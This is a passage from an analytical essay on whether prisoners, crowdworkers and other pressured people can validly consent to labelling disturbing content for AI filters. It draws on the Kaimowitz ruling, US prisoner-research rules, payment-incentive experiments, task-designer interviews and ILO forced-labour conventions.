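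Researchers also abused people who were poor but not confined. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021), an article on the ethics of crowdsourcing, traces American research rules partly to the Tuskegee syphilis study, which ran from 1932 to 1972. Researchers recruited 399 poor Black men with latent syphilis by promising them free healthcare, then left them untreated to watch the disease progress. The deception alone invalidated the men's consent.

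### Kaimowitz and consent in confinement

In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), the Wayne County Circuit Court considered whether confinement could invalidate consent even without deception or threats. The case concerned a man the judges called John Doe, who had been charged with murder and rape. The state had kept him in a psychiatric hospital for 17 years without trying him. Doctors proposed experimental brain surgery to control his aggression. Doe signed a consent form, his parents agreed, and two review committees approved.

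The judges held that consent must be competent, knowing and voluntary, and that involuntary mental patients could not give such consent to experimental brain surgery. Doe's competence was in doubt because hospital staff had made nearly all his decisions for years. Nobody could make a knowing choice, since doctors understood so little about what the surgery would do. The choice was not voluntary either, because his release might depend on cooperating. Staff even decided whether he could have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family. The judges called this an "inherently coercive atmosphere", which could exist without direct pressure from anyone. A psychiatrist who testified preferred the word "pressure", because to him "coercion" implied something deliberate. Fisher later called much the same thing structural coercion.

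This was a narrow ruling by a trial court. The judges accepted that the same patients could consent to established brain operations, but set a higher standard for consent when a procedure was experimental, dangerous and intrusive. Labelling is far less dangerous, and a recruiter can show applicants samples of the material, so many prisoners could give competent and knowing consent to labelling.

The judges' worry about voluntariness applies more readily to labelling. Doe had agreed partly to show his doctors that he was cooperative, and the state's director of mental health testified that confined patients tend to tell doctors what they think the doctors want to hear. If prisoners likewise choose the labels they think are wanted, the pressure that casts doubt on their consent will also produce conformity bias. But the director was speaking from experience with patients, and nobody had measured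 the effect on anything like a label.

### The National Commission and the Belmont Report

Members and staff of the National Commission visited four prisons and interviewed inmates. At Jackson State Prison in Michigan, which had one of the country's largest research programmes, participants said they valued the opportunity and felt free to withdraw. Inmates who had not taken part did not object to others doing so.

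The National Commission said that respecting prisoners could mean letting them decide for themselves, as they would outside, or protecting them if they regularly agree to things they would avoid in better circumstances. The commissioners chose protection, concluding that prisons lacked the conditions for a sufficiently voluntary choice, even though nearly all the participants said they had volunteered freely.

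This reasoning is vulnerable to the surgery objection, since a patient with appendicitis also agrees to something he would avoid in better circumstances. The commissioners also thought it unjust for researchers to recruit prisoners, merely because they were easy to reach, for kinds of research that better-placed people would refuse, however small the risks. On that view, a project can treat prisoners unfairly even if every one of them validly consents.

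The commissioners also wanted prisoners to have better alternatives to taking part in research. Most research that did not benefit the participants could go ahead only in prisons that met a long list of standards, such as avoiding overcrowding, providing good medical care and offering other work at comparable pay. A prisoner there could turn down a study and still have paid work and medical care. Prisoners also had to be able to complain to outsiders without censorship.

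In 1978 the same commission produced the Belmont Report, which sets out three principles for all research on people. Respect for persons means honouring people's choices and protecting those whose autonomy is limited. Beneficence means weighing benefits against risks, and justice means sharing both fairly. The report became the basis of the Common Rule, the US policy on human research. That policy requires committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) to review most studies of human subjects before they begin.

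### Subpart C applied to a prison labelling project

In 1978 the US health department, now called HHS, wrote special rules for research on prisoners as Subpart C of Part 46 of its regulations. The department barred most kinds of research on prisoners instead of adopting the commission's standards for their living conditions. Subpart C applies to research that HHS conducts or supports, and it covers anyone held involuntarily in a penal institution, including people awaiting trial.

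Suppose a university with an HHS grant wants 40 prisoners to label threats, stories of sexual abuse and descriptions of torture for four hours a day. The researchers will use the labels to train a filter and will compare them with labels from people outside prison to learn whether imprisonment affects judgment. Because the researchers are studying the prisoners' own judgments, the prisoners are human subjects and a review board must approve the project. Most of the board's members must have no connection with the prison, and at least one must be a prisoner or a qualified representative of prisoners.

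The board first has to decide whether the research is of a permitted kind. There are four main categories:

- studies of incarceration and criminal behaviour, if they involve no more than minimal risk and inconvenience
- studies of prisons as institutions or of prisoners as incarcerated persons, with the same limit
- research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners, such as hepatitis or addiction, after HHS has consulted experts and published a notice
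- research on practices that are likely to improve the participants' own health or well-being

Training a filter fits none of these. The comparison might count as a study of prisoners as incarcerated persons, but only if the risk is no greater than healthy people normally face in daily life or routine examinations. Four hours a day of labelling material about torture and abuse would be hard to fit within that limit. The university might argue instead that labelling is job training and improves the prisoners' well-being. The National Commission had advised boards to examine such claims carefully, and here the board could ask whether anyone has found work afterwards. The project would probably be refused at this stage, but the other conditions are still a useful checklist for a prison considering labelling work.

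One of them limits the advantages of taking part. If kitchen work pays 50 cents an hour and labelling pays $8, the board must consider whether the difference would impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. This is the problem of undue inducement, judged by prison standards. To avoid it, the commission had suggested that the university pay the full $8, with 50 cents going to the prisoner and the rest to his family, to a fund for all inmates or to him on release. A sponsor would then save nothing by choosing prisoners. But as Millum and Garnett's argument about cutting payments implies, the arrangement does not make the prisoner any freer.

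The risks must also be comparable to those that volunteers outside prison would accept. The university could check by advertising the same job outside. If applicants insist on two-hour shifts and counselling, it should not ask prisoners to work four-hour shifts without counselling. Subpart C does not specify which volunteers to compare with. The test would mean little if the university recruited people who were close to destitution, so the board should ask what people with other acceptable jobs would agree to.

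Selection must be fair and free from arbitrary interference, so the governor could not reserve the work for his favourites or assign it to troublemakers. Researchers must explain the project in language the prisoners understand. A warning about "sensitive content" would be a poor substitute for describing the torture texts. If participants may need care afterwards, the university must arrange it, even for those released before the project ends.

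Finally, the parole board must not take participation into account, and prisoners must know this in advance. That removes the incentive that most troubled the judges in *Kaimowitz*, but prisons offer many others. The Common Rule also requires that people who refuse to take part lose no benefits to which they are otherwise entitled. This writes a moral baseline into law, but because it covers only entitlements, it might not protect privileges.

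### When protection becomes exclusion

Thirty years after the commission's report, HHS asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, to review these rules. The institute's committee released its proposals in 2006 and published them in full as *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007). It recommended that boards weigh a study's risks and benefits for each participant rather than ask which category the study belongs to. Under a category system, boards can approve a study with poor safeguards and have to reject one that would help its participants.

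The case for change was strongest in medicine. In 1997 New York State's prisons held an estimated 9,456 people with HIV, of whom eight were enrolled in clinical trials. Prisoners told the committee that they wanted access to research. Exclusion from a trial could seriously harm a patient who had few treatments available.

The committee still wanted limits on prison research. It would have barred early drug trials and cosmetic testing in prisons, and required at least half the subjects in most biomedical studies to come from outside prison. *Review Committee Suggests Overhaul of Prisoner Research Regulations* (2006), in Correctional News, reported that the committee also wanted an on-site prisoner advocate for clinical trials. The committee proposed covering people on parole and probation, who made up 4.9 million of the nearly 7 million adults under correctional supervision. It found that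 most research on prisoners fell outside Subpart C, often without any review, because only three of 17 federal agencies applied the rules.

*Human subjects research with prisoners* (Obasogie and Reiter, 2010) challenged several assumptions behind the reform, including that weighing risks and benefits would protect prisoners well enough. Daniel Murphy, a professor and former federal prisoner, asked the committee why researchers were so drawn to two million prisoners in a country of 275 million people, if not because prisoners were under control. The HHS categories were still in force in June 2026, according to *Permitted research involving prisoners* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules.

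The labelling project would probably fail under the Institute of Medicine's approach too. The committee wanted research to involve prisoners only if it could benefit them, and was influenced by the view that payment does not count as a benefit when boards weigh risks. A better filter would mainly help other people. The argument against excluding prisoners is also weaker for labelling than for HIV trials, because a prison can replace lost wages by offering other paid work but may have no substitute for an experimental drug.

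The rule about recruiting half the subjects outside would suit labelling well, although the committee proposed it for biomedical research. Researchers would learn whether free people accept the work, and they would have a second set of labels for the same texts, which they could use to look for distortion.

### Research about people and data from people

If the university dropped its comparison and used the prisoners' labels only to train the filter, the prisoners would still read the same texts for the same hours. But on a common reading of the law, they would no longer be human subjects, so none of Subpart C's conditions would apply.

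Labelling usually escapes the Common Rule because of how the rule defines research and human subjects. Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual *about whom* a researcher obtains information, either by dealing with the person or by using identifiable private data. A labeller who marks a message as a threat produces information about the message. The rule also binds only institutions that take federal money or have agreed to follow it, so a company that pays for its own labelling may fall outside it whatever the labels are about.

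*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) defends the distinction between data about workers and data that merely comes from them. In one study it discusses, one group of workers wrote questions about a passage for 15 cents each. Another group tried to write questions that a model would get wrong, and earned 15 cents extra for each success. The researchers compared the two groups to see how the task affected what people wrote, so the workers were subjects. In another study, workers tagged parts of speech to train a model. The researchers learned about the model but nothing of interest about the taggers.

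Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that a worker hired to do the same task should have the same status. Either both are subjects or both are part of the research team. A researcher who tags her own data is plainly not experimenting on herself. If supplying useful information were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one.

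The symmetry argument is convincing for checkable tasks but weaker for value judgments. A researcher who tags nouns herself instead of using a hundred workers gets much the same dataset, but if she replaces a hundred people's preferences between chatbot answers with her own, she is measuring something else. Preference data that is supposed to show what people want resembles an opinion survey, and survey respondents are usually human subjects. Shmueli and colleagues cite University of Washington guidance that asking workers what they think about something usually yields information about them. The argument works better when workers apply a company's written rule, because the researcher is not then seeking their own opinions.

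Doing the same task does not make researchers and workers equally free to stop. A researcher who finds the abuse unbearable can usually stop without losing her salary, while a worker may lose her day's pay. Kaushik and colleagues accept that people who are not research subjects can still face serious risks, and they want employment and workplace-safety law to protect them. This is sensible where those laws cover the worker. But *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to research on language models, notes that crowdworkers often cannot sue or file complaints as ordinary employees can. The law also makes exceptions for prison work, including some in forced-labour law.

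Review boards apply the definition of human-subjects research differently. Whittier College's board suggests that interviews about things or policies may not count, while Loyola University's guidance covers published research that involves interacting with participants, regardless of whom the data is about. New York University's board treated building crowdsourced language datasets as exempt from its oversight, according to *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021).

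The distinction also creates a loophole. In one project, workers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and the researchers classified the offensive language in the conversations. Someone could later use such data to study which workers were most inclined to write abuse, or were best at it. If one team both recruited the workers and did this study, it would need ethics review. But if one team collects the conversations and releases them under anonymous worker codes, and a second team analyses them, neither may need review, because the first does not study the workers and the second never interacts with them.

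Kaushik and colleagues would close part of this gap by adding "releases" to the list of things a researcher might do with information about people. The first team would then need approval before it recruited anyone. The addition would not cover a team that keeps its data private and splits its work into two protocols, so they also suggest that boards review related studies together. Neither change would cover workers who provide data only about the texts.

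### Risks beyond pay

Shmueli and colleagues read the rules more broadly and see the status of many labellers as a grey area. They also argue that researchers should apply the Belmont principles whether or not a board requires it. In their view, the field had come to assume that fair pay settled the ethical questions. They found that 703 of 6,776 papers at three leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020 used crowdworkers. Of these 703, 122 discussed payment and 14 mentioned review by an ethics board or an exemption from it. Some of the others may have had a review without mentioning it.

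Pay does not remove the psychological risk. Annotators of broadcast news at the Linguistic Data Consortium, a US data organisation, reported feeling overwhelmed and having nightmares about their tasks. Shmueli and colleagues conclude that labelling disturbing material may exceed the minimal-risk threshold, depending on the content and the worker's sensitivity to it.

Labelling can also expose the people who do it. What a worker marks as hateful may reveal her politics, and platforms may record how long she took to decide. Worker codes on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing platform, have sometimes led to a worker's public product reviews and from there to her name. For a migrant who labels political abuse in her own language, being identified could be more dangerous than being underpaid.

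Researchers may recruit vulnerable people without knowing it. The Common Rule requires additional safeguards for groups including prisoners, children and economically disadvantaged people, but a platform may not tell researchers who is doing the work. The rule's safeguards for economically disadvantaged people are also much less specific than Subpart C's for prisoners, and the rule has no equivalent list of conditions for migrants whose permits tie them to an employer.

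Shmueli and colleagues stop short of recommending that every crowdworker count as a human subject. They worry that slow reviews would put universities at a disadvantage to companies, which often need no review. Moving the work to companies would leave labellers with less protection.

### What dataset papers disclose

Later evidence suggests that disclosure is still incomplete. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices. It counted a topic such as consent as covered if the documentation addressed any one of several points under it. Even by that lenient standard, few datasets had anything on consent, privacy or harmful content. Just over half of the crowdsourced ones stated whether workers were paid, and independent ethics reviews were rare. Much of the missing consent information concerns the people whose voices were recorded,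 so the audit is better evidence of poor documentation in general than of how developers treat labellers.

*SURE* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct example of harmful-content labelling, using a dataset from the South Korean company Korea Telecom. Crowdworkers helped produce its 17,278 risky prompts and 35,615 responses. One prompt asks how to prepare for suicide by poisoning, and another asks for a site to sell sex videos on. Workers scored responses from 0 to 4 by checking for elements such as a refusal and a reason for it.

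The researchers hired the workers through a data company, and told it to warn them that the material might be harmful and to explain that the purpose was AI safety. The company set the pay, at what the researchers call reasonable rates, and did not have to give the researchers any information about the workers' characteristics. The researchers also used language models to generate some of the data, to reduce people's exposure to harmful material. Their ethics statement gives no pay figures and does not mention psychological support, an ethics review or a right to refuse items.

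Han and colleagues justify the lack of information about workers by pointing to their detailed guidelines, which were meant to stop workers' personal characteristics from affecting the data. This is plausible when workers check whether a response contains a refusal, but less so when they invent prompts that might cause harm. The justification also addresses only the data's accuracy, since guidelines cannot show whether a worker understood the warning or could afford to turn the job down.

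The Nuremberg Code does not let an experimenter delegate the duty to check consent. It did not bind Korea Telecom's researchers, because they were commissioning labels rather than experimenting on the workers. But the reason for the duty applies to them too, because a contractor that has promised thousands of labels has little incentive to find out that its workers would rather not make them.

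## Trials, surveys and interviews on how people under pressure decide

Ethics committees often keep payments low because they fear undue inducement, where a large sum leads people to ignore risks. Researchers can test that fear by offering people different amounts to join the same study. The results are good evidence about undue inducement but much weaker evidence about whether someone who needs the money could have refused, which is the harder question for labellers.

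### Payment trials inside real clinical studies

Much of the earlier debate relied on hypothetical cases. In *The influence of risk and monetary payment on the research participation decision*, people read recruitment notices and consent documents for imaginary biomedical projects. Higher payments made them more willing to take part at every level of risk, but did not seem to make them overlook the risks. Because they would never receive the drug or the money, they may have judged more calmly than people facing a real decision.

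Scott Halpern, a professor of medicine and medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues made real offers of payment to people deciding whether to join two clinical trials. One trial compared ways of helping people with depression stop smoking, and the other tested whether a game could get hospital patients out of bed and walking. The researchers randomly assigned 654 people considering the smoking trial and 642 considering the walking trial to different payments, and recorded how many agreed to join. The Hospitalist (2021), a medical news outlet, described the results.

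| Trial | No payment | Lower payment | Higher payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 22% | 36% ($200) | 47% ($500) |
| Walking in hospital | 45% | 48% ($100) | 43% ($300) |

Money clearly raised enrolment in the smoking trial but made no significant difference in the walking trial. Halpern's explanation was that walking carried so little risk that few people's decisions depended on money.

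Higher enrolment is not in itself undue inducement, any more than a wage is. The researchers looked for a more specific pattern. Patients rated the risks on a ten-point scale, and those who see more risk should normally be less willing to join. If payment makes people ignore risk, this reluctance should fade as the payment rises. In simplified form, the test is

log odds of joining = a + b × payment + c × risk + d × (payment × risk),

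where c is negative if risk puts people off, and d is positive if payment weakens that effect.

Suppose that without payment, 50% of patients who see little risk join, and 20% of those who see a lot. Their odds of joining are 1 and 0.25, a fourfold difference. A payment that doubles everyone's odds raises the two rates to 67% and 33%. More people join, but the odds still differ fourfold, so risk affects the decision as much as before. If the payment instead raised the second rate to 60%, risk would hardly matter, and d would be positive.

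Halpern's team found no sign of this in either trial. Their noninferiority tests also ruled out an effect larger than a chosen limit in both trials. The upper end of the confidence interval for the combined term's odds ratio, where 1 means no effect, was 1.15 in the smoking trial and 0.99 in the walking trial.

This test relies on the risks patients perceive, so it would not detect an effect if payment made everyone underestimate those risks. But larger payments did not significantly change how risky patients thought the trials were, how well they understood the trials or how long they spent on the risk sections of the consent form.

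Payment did not attract poorer patients more strongly than richer ones either. Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, later reanalysed the same data and found that payment was associated with a smaller enrolment gap between Black and White patients. Paying people to take part can make research fairer when it draws in disadvantaged groups who are missing from trials that should represent them, although ethicists have worried that money shifts the burdens of research onto those groups. Labelling firms can seldom make this fairness argument when they recruit very poor people for work that others avoid.

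Three commentators on the study pointed out that bioethicists disagree about what undue inducement is, so Halpern's definition may not capture every concern. For example, someone could judge a risk accurately and still accept it for a sum she will later think too small. But the commentators conceded that anyone who wants to limit payments may now have to explain where the limit should be.

That concession covers a fairly narrow range of offers. *The effectiveness of incentives for research participation*, a systematic review of randomised trials, found only six eligible articles among 11,653 records. All but one of the trials took place in the United States, and the payments ranged from $2 to $500. For someone living on a dollar a day, $500 is more than a year's income, and few American patients can have been offered that much relative to what they had. The trials were also mostly safe. In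 *Does offering an incentive payment improve recruitment to clinical trials*, researchers offered patients £100 for joining any of five low-risk trials and did not ask them about risk.

A common argument for allowing large payments to research participants depends on the research being safe. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* cites the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, who accepts that people may take more risks for money but argues that those risks are not unreasonable for most of them, because research has safeguards to predict and limit harm. Most labelling is not reviewed beforehand, so a firm could set ten hours of torture footage a day without a committee first deciding that this is reasonable to offer anyone. Evidence that applicants weigh risks sensibly is therefore less reassuring for labelling than for research.

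### High pay as a sign of danger

People may also treat high pay as a sign of danger. Cryder, London and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Informative inducement* with three experiments that used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which stimulates nerve cells in the brain with magnetic fields. In one, people read about a study that paid either $25 or $1,000 and rated its risk from 1 to 7. Those who saw the higher figure rated the same procedure as riskier.

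In another experiment, participants believed that researchers were recruiting them for either brain stimulation or a simple blood draw, at $25, $100 or $1,000. They could read as many pages about the study as they liked before deciding. *High pay*, a trade report on the work from Relias Media, gives reading times for brain stimulation of one minute at $25 and three and a half minutes at $1,000. Better-paid participants were also more likely to read about contraindications, the medical reasons for not taking part. In the last experiment, the researchers told people that the payment was appropriate to the level of risk, and the link between pay and perceived risk grew stronger.

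Cryder's team recruited some participants through a New York Times science blog and others through a mobile laboratory in Pittsburgh neighbourhoods, partly to see whether poorer people responded differently. The two groups judged the risks similarly, which is evidence against the idea that poor people in particular stop thinking when they see a large sum. Nobody in the experiments stood to lose a livelihood by declining, so the finding does not cover people whose rent depends on the answer.

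*When money talks* notes that other researchers have not always found the same link between higher pay and perceived risk, and Halpern's patients did not rate the better-paid offers as riskier. Perhaps payment is a stronger clue when people know little else about a procedure. But *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials* found that healthy volunteers in early drug trials, who stay in a clinic for money, balance risk against payment and tend to associate higher pay with greater danger.

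The same habit could mislead people about badly paid work. George Loewenstein, one of Cryder's co-authors, said in WashU's *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels* that the research suggests people assume low-paying studies are not risky. If labellers think likewise, a task that pays a few cents will look harmless even if the texts are suicide notes. Paying more for disturbing texts than for shop reviews would then give workers some warning as well as compensation.

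### What applicants try to find out

People who read for longer do not necessarily make better decisions, because they can spend the time looking for reasons to say yes. In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) ran two experiments, with 671 and 406 participants, and in one of them paid people to eat insects. Participants who stood to earn more sought out encouragement to go ahead more often.

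This looks like self-deception, but it can be rational. Suppose someone receives a payment m for taking a gamble, and has a probability p of losing €12. On average she gains if

m − 12p > 0, or p < m/12.

She should accept €2 only if the chance of loss is below 17%, but she should accept €10 unless it is above 83%. At the higher payment, she needs little reassurance to accept and strong evidence to refuse, so it makes sense for her to look for different information. Ambuehl found that a substantial minority of his participants made bad decisions, but higher payments did not make those decisions worse in a way that would justify capping payments.

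In *Who Opts In?*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) studied who accepts this gamble in a laboratory. They offered participants €2, €6 or €10 to take an even chance of losing €12 or nothing. Participants could find out whether they would lose the €12 by checking a list of completed sums, typically 60 of them. They would lose nothing if most of the answers were correct, and €12 if most were wrong. Anyone with enough patience could work this out, but checking was tedious, more so for some people than for others.

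Raising the payment from €2 to €10 increased participation by just under 15 percentage points when the list had 25 sums, and by over 45 points when it had 100. The extra participants were disproportionately people who found the information hard to process. People with the lowest scores on a cognitive test were 7.8 points more likely than those with the highest to accept and then be disappointed, and 8.8 points more likely to turn down a gamble that would have paid. When the researchers removed the choice of how much to learn, these differences in who took part disappeared.

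Cryder's participants may have taken the payment as a warning. Ambuehl and colleagues ruled this out by telling everyone the odds, so their experiment isolates a different effect, which depends on how much work it takes to understand the offer. A labelling contract in an applicant's third language, with a line about "sensitive content", resembles the list of 100 sums, while a page of sample texts would be closer to the list of 25. A firm that raises pay for disturbing work without making the risks easier to understand may recruit more of the people who understand them least. It could avoid this by explaining the risks more clearly, without cutting the pay.

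Payment can also affect what applicants reveal. CHIBE's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility*, a post from a University of Pennsylvania research centre, describes a randomised survey experiment in which offering money led some people to lie about whether they qualified. The size of the payment made no difference. Up to 23% of those offered money lied, according to BioEdge's *When research participation pays, some people lie*. A labelling firm that screens out applicants with a history of trauma should expect some of them to hide it, and paying less would probably not prevent this.

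### Asking people whether they felt pressed

Halpern's team also gave participants a questionnaire about coercion. More than 70% in every smoking group and more than 93% in every walking group reported no coercion. The amount offered made no significant difference. The researchers could question only people who had joined, so they did not learn how much pressure those who declined had felt.

The patients in the walking trial were in hospital and depended on staff for their care, yet few reported any pressure. Prisoners depend on staff for much more, but when the National Commission interviewed inmates at Jackson State Prison in the 1970s, research participants also said they were free to withdraw. How much to trust such answers depends on what respondents think will happen to them afterwards.

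Suppose 50 of 100 prisoners felt pressured to join a labelling scheme, but only 20 of those 50 would tell an interviewer. The survey would show that 20% felt pressure, and 30 of the 80 prisoners who denied it would be hiding it. An admission of pressure is better evidence than a denial because a prisoner usually has more to lose by complaining than by reassuring. Interviewers from outside the prison could reduce the problem by keeping answers from staff and also speaking to prisoners who declined to join or have since been released, but they could not remove it while prisoners doubted the promise of secrecy.

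Even an honest answer about pressure describes how a person felt. On accounts that define coercion by what the other party does, that feeling does not settle whether the person was coerced. A prisoner may be grateful for a labelling job that restores his family visits without knowing that the governor cancelled them to get prisoners to join the scheme. A free worker may feel intense pressure from her rent although nobody has threatened her. Self-report is more useful for finding out what people believed. Investigators can ask "What did you think would happen if you said no?" and compare the answer with the prison's rules and records.

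Researchers can also listen to recruitment conversations. *Participants' perspectives on payment for research participation* analysed conversations between trial coordinators and potential participants, then interviewed participants. Many named money as a reason for joining, but their reasoning did not suggest undue influence. In a prison, recordings of recruitment could show whether an officer had hinted that joining would help with parole, which a prisoner might be afraid to report.

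### What content workers learn before they start

People applying to label harmful content often have little information to weigh. For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 task designers, who write labelling tasks and post them on platforms. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in universities, and all but one were in the United States. Most had run tasks involving hate speech or stereotypes.

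The designers followed no common standard for warning workers. One thought an accurate description of the task was warning enough. One listed keywords such as "toxicity" and "minority groups", and another wrote that there might be sensitive or controversial material. Others explicitly mentioned hate speech or warned of fear and depression. The designers also differed in how they judged what workers could bear. One assumed that regular internet users would already be hardened to such content, while another reviewed the material with colleagues to agree on a threshold. A worker wrote to one designer that a task had given him post-traumatic stress disorder.

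Company guidelines did little to reduce these differences. One designer said that failing to inform workers would have no consequences, even though the company had a policy on informing them. All the academics said their review boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules on human subjects.

Several designers held back information to protect their data. If workers know a study is about bias, they may start to see bias everywhere. One designer described a task as collecting opinions about a computer system and left out the sensitive topic. The concern is reasonable when the aim is to record spontaneous reactions, but weaker when workers apply written definitions of hate speech, since they must read those definitions before they start.

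A warning can also change the labels by changing who stays. If the people whom racist abuse hurts most leave, those who remain may judge it more leniently, which would be a systematic error. One designer turned off a platform filter that limited recruitment to people who had opted into sensitive tasks, because the project needed workers who were sensitive to the material. This may have improved the sample, but it meant showing the material to people who had never agreed to see such material.

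Other designers thought that warnings improved the work. One had noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly, and suspected that they were avoiding painful memories. Another expected warnings and support to build a good reputation and attract careful workers. Qian and colleagues did not compare labels from workers who had and had not received a warning, so these impressions from interviews do not show which group of designers is right.

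### What workers asked for

In a companion study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and 3 platform representatives. The groups met separately, which let workers speak without a client in the room. Participants described tasks they had worked on, then criticised and altered mock-ups of warnings and filters.

Many workers wanted to know what the images or texts would contain, and one asked for clear definitions of severity. Another had taken on an upsetting task that its designer evidently had not considered sensitive. Similar disagreements have arisen over labelling in Kenya. Workers disagreed more about filters. Some preferred to decide task by task, because a filter could leave them with less work. Others wanted to block particular categories, and one was willing to lose tasks to protect their own mental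 health.

One designer predicted that most workers would switch on a filter for sensitive tasks, leaving too few participants. If so, there is reason to doubt the consent that designers obtain now, because workers who would avoid a task if they knew what it contained have not given informed consent to it. But the prediction may be wrong. The sessions collected opinions about mock-ups, and nobody measured how many workers turn down a real task after reading a detailed warning.

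Workers do not always know their own limits. One realised only after seeing a violent fight that they never wanted another task showing someone getting injured. Another had grown used to harmful content. A designer worried that the work numbs people until they stop noticing its effects. A warning at sign-up cannot deal with this, because a worker's state may change in the months after they agree. Full-time labellers have to decide every working day whether to continue, while their exposure accumulates and their households come to rely on the wage, whereas patients in Halpern's smoking trial decided once whether to join a reviewed study.

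The groups disagreed about pay. One worker earned $12.50 an hour, and several thought $30 to $50 would be fair. A designer objected that extra money would lead people who are sensitive to such content to go ahead "without even looking back". Another accepted a premium but did not want to advertise it, in case workers ignored the warning. Halpern's results give some reason to think this fear is exaggerated, at least for modest risks. Cryder's results suggest that hiding the premium could be counterproductive, because workers would lose a clue that the task is unpleasant.

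### The cost of stopping

Information helps less if a worker cannot act on it. One crowdworker found part of a task far too distressing and wanted to skip it, but "had no option than to complete it". Several thought that workers who stop because of the content should receive part of the payment. In the earlier interviews, a designer had told workers that they could leave at any time without harm to themselves. Leaving did not affect their standing on the platform, but they lost their pay. That loss may matter little to someone working for spare cash, but it could decide whether a worker stays if she has spent the morning on a task and needs the money for dinner.

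Designers also lose evidence of the problem. One said the platform offered a feedback form only to people who finished, so those who left in distress never saw it. Another adapted a survey tool to ask people for feedback as they tried to leave. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the co-design study probably over-represents workers who have stayed in the field. All its participants were in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, so it is weak evidence about refugees or the poorest outsourced workers.

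A platform executive suggested telling workers the odds of meeting harmful material, such as 1 in 100, and letting them swap a harmful question for five harmless ones at the same total pay. That would give workers a real alternative, but a worker paid by the task might not have time for the extra questions. The platform would also need enough harmless work to offer, and some workers' experience suggests it may not have it.

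### The part of consent that remains untested

The studies cover different parts of valid consent.

| Study | Information | Judgment of risk | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern's payment trials | Understanding and time spent on risks | Whether pay makes risk count for less | Only feelings of pressure among those who joined |
| Cryder and colleagues | Time spent reading | Whether pay changes perceived risk | Not tested |
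| Ambuehl and colleagues | Effort spent on learning | Whether people accept bad gambles | Not tested |
| Interviews with task designers | Which warnings designers give | Designers' guesses | Designers' accounts of exit rules |
| Co-design sessions | Which warnings workers want | Workers' accounts of their limits | Workers' accounts of being unable to stop |

None of these studies changed what people would face if they said no. The experiments varied the payment, but most of the philosophical dispute about the unemployed woman is over her alternatives. A more direct test would be to offer a random half of a firm's harmful-content labellers the same hours and pay for harmless work. If, say, 60% of those with the offer left harmful-content labelling within a month, compared with 10% of the others, then about half the workforce had been doing it only because they had nothing equally good to move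 to.

That result would not prove their earlier consent invalid, because their previous alternatives might have been worse but still acceptable. But it would give the firm a measure of dependence instead of a guess. The firm could also compare the labels of those who moved and those who stayed, to see whether reluctant workers had judged the texts differently. The same test would be harder to run with prisoners or migrants on tied permits, because the prison or the immigration authority would first have to guarantee that nobody would suffer for switching, and the workers would have to believe it.

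## Prison work and the Finnish prisons that label data

A prison that offers prisoners a labelling job also controls what happens to those who turn it down. Staff decide how long prisoners spend outside their cells, who may visit them and what goes into their parole reports. In most countries, an ordinary employer who used powers like these to fill vacancies would break the law. The main treaty on forced labour makes an exception for convicted prisoners, but that exception depends partly on whether they work for the state or a company.

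### The exception for convicts

The legal definition of forced labour comes from the Forced Labour Convention of 1930 (Convention 29), a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. Under that definition, labour is forced if the worker has not volunteered and faces "the menace of any penalty". The ILO counts the loss of rights or privileges as a penalty, so a prison governor who cancels family visits to make a prisoner label data is using one.

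Much prison work would meet this definition if there were no exception for it. According to *Labouring behind bars*, a study from Birkbeck, University of London (Jarman and Heard, 2023), the exception applies only if a court has convicted the prisoner and a public authority supervises and controls the work. The prison also must not hire the prisoner out to private individuals, companies or associations, or place him at their disposal.

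Convention 105, adopted in 1957, narrows the exception. States may not use compulsory labour to punish political opposition or strikes, to discriminate against a racial, social, national or religious group, or to develop the economy. So a government could not punish the organisers of a strike at a data firm by jailing them and making them label data. Each convention was in force in about 180 countries by mid-2023.

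Suppose a government wants a filter that recognises death threats. Under Convention 29, it could order convicted prisoners to classify threats for its own police, pay them nothing and punish those who refused. It could not give the same order to people awaiting trial, or make convicts do the work for an AI company. These rules apply however disturbing the texts are. Jarman and Heard conclude that only domestic law and politics limit what work states can compel in the prisons they run.

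The UN's minimum standards for prisons, known as the Nelson Mandela Rules, cover the work itself in more detail. According to *Prison work* (2026), a guide from Penal Reform International, which campaigns for fairer criminal justice, the rules call for health professionals to assess whether prisoners are physically and mentally fit for a job. They also rule out work meant to cause suffering and let prisoners choose their work where possible. A prison that followed these rules might well decide against having inmates read death threats all day. But the rules are not binding, and prisoners cannot enforce them in court unless their country has written them into law.

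The United States, which has more prisoners than any other country, has ratified Convention 105 but not Convention 29. The Senate rejected Convention 29 in 1991 because American states were increasingly contracting out prisons to private companies. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution abolished slavery and involuntary servitude in 1865, but has its own exception for "punishment for crime". Prisoners continue to challenge how states use their labour. In a case filed in Alabama in 2023, the plaintiffs allege that the state hires prisoners out to employers, a practice known as convict leasing, and that this generates an estimated $450 million a year.

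### Whether a prisoner can volunteer for a company

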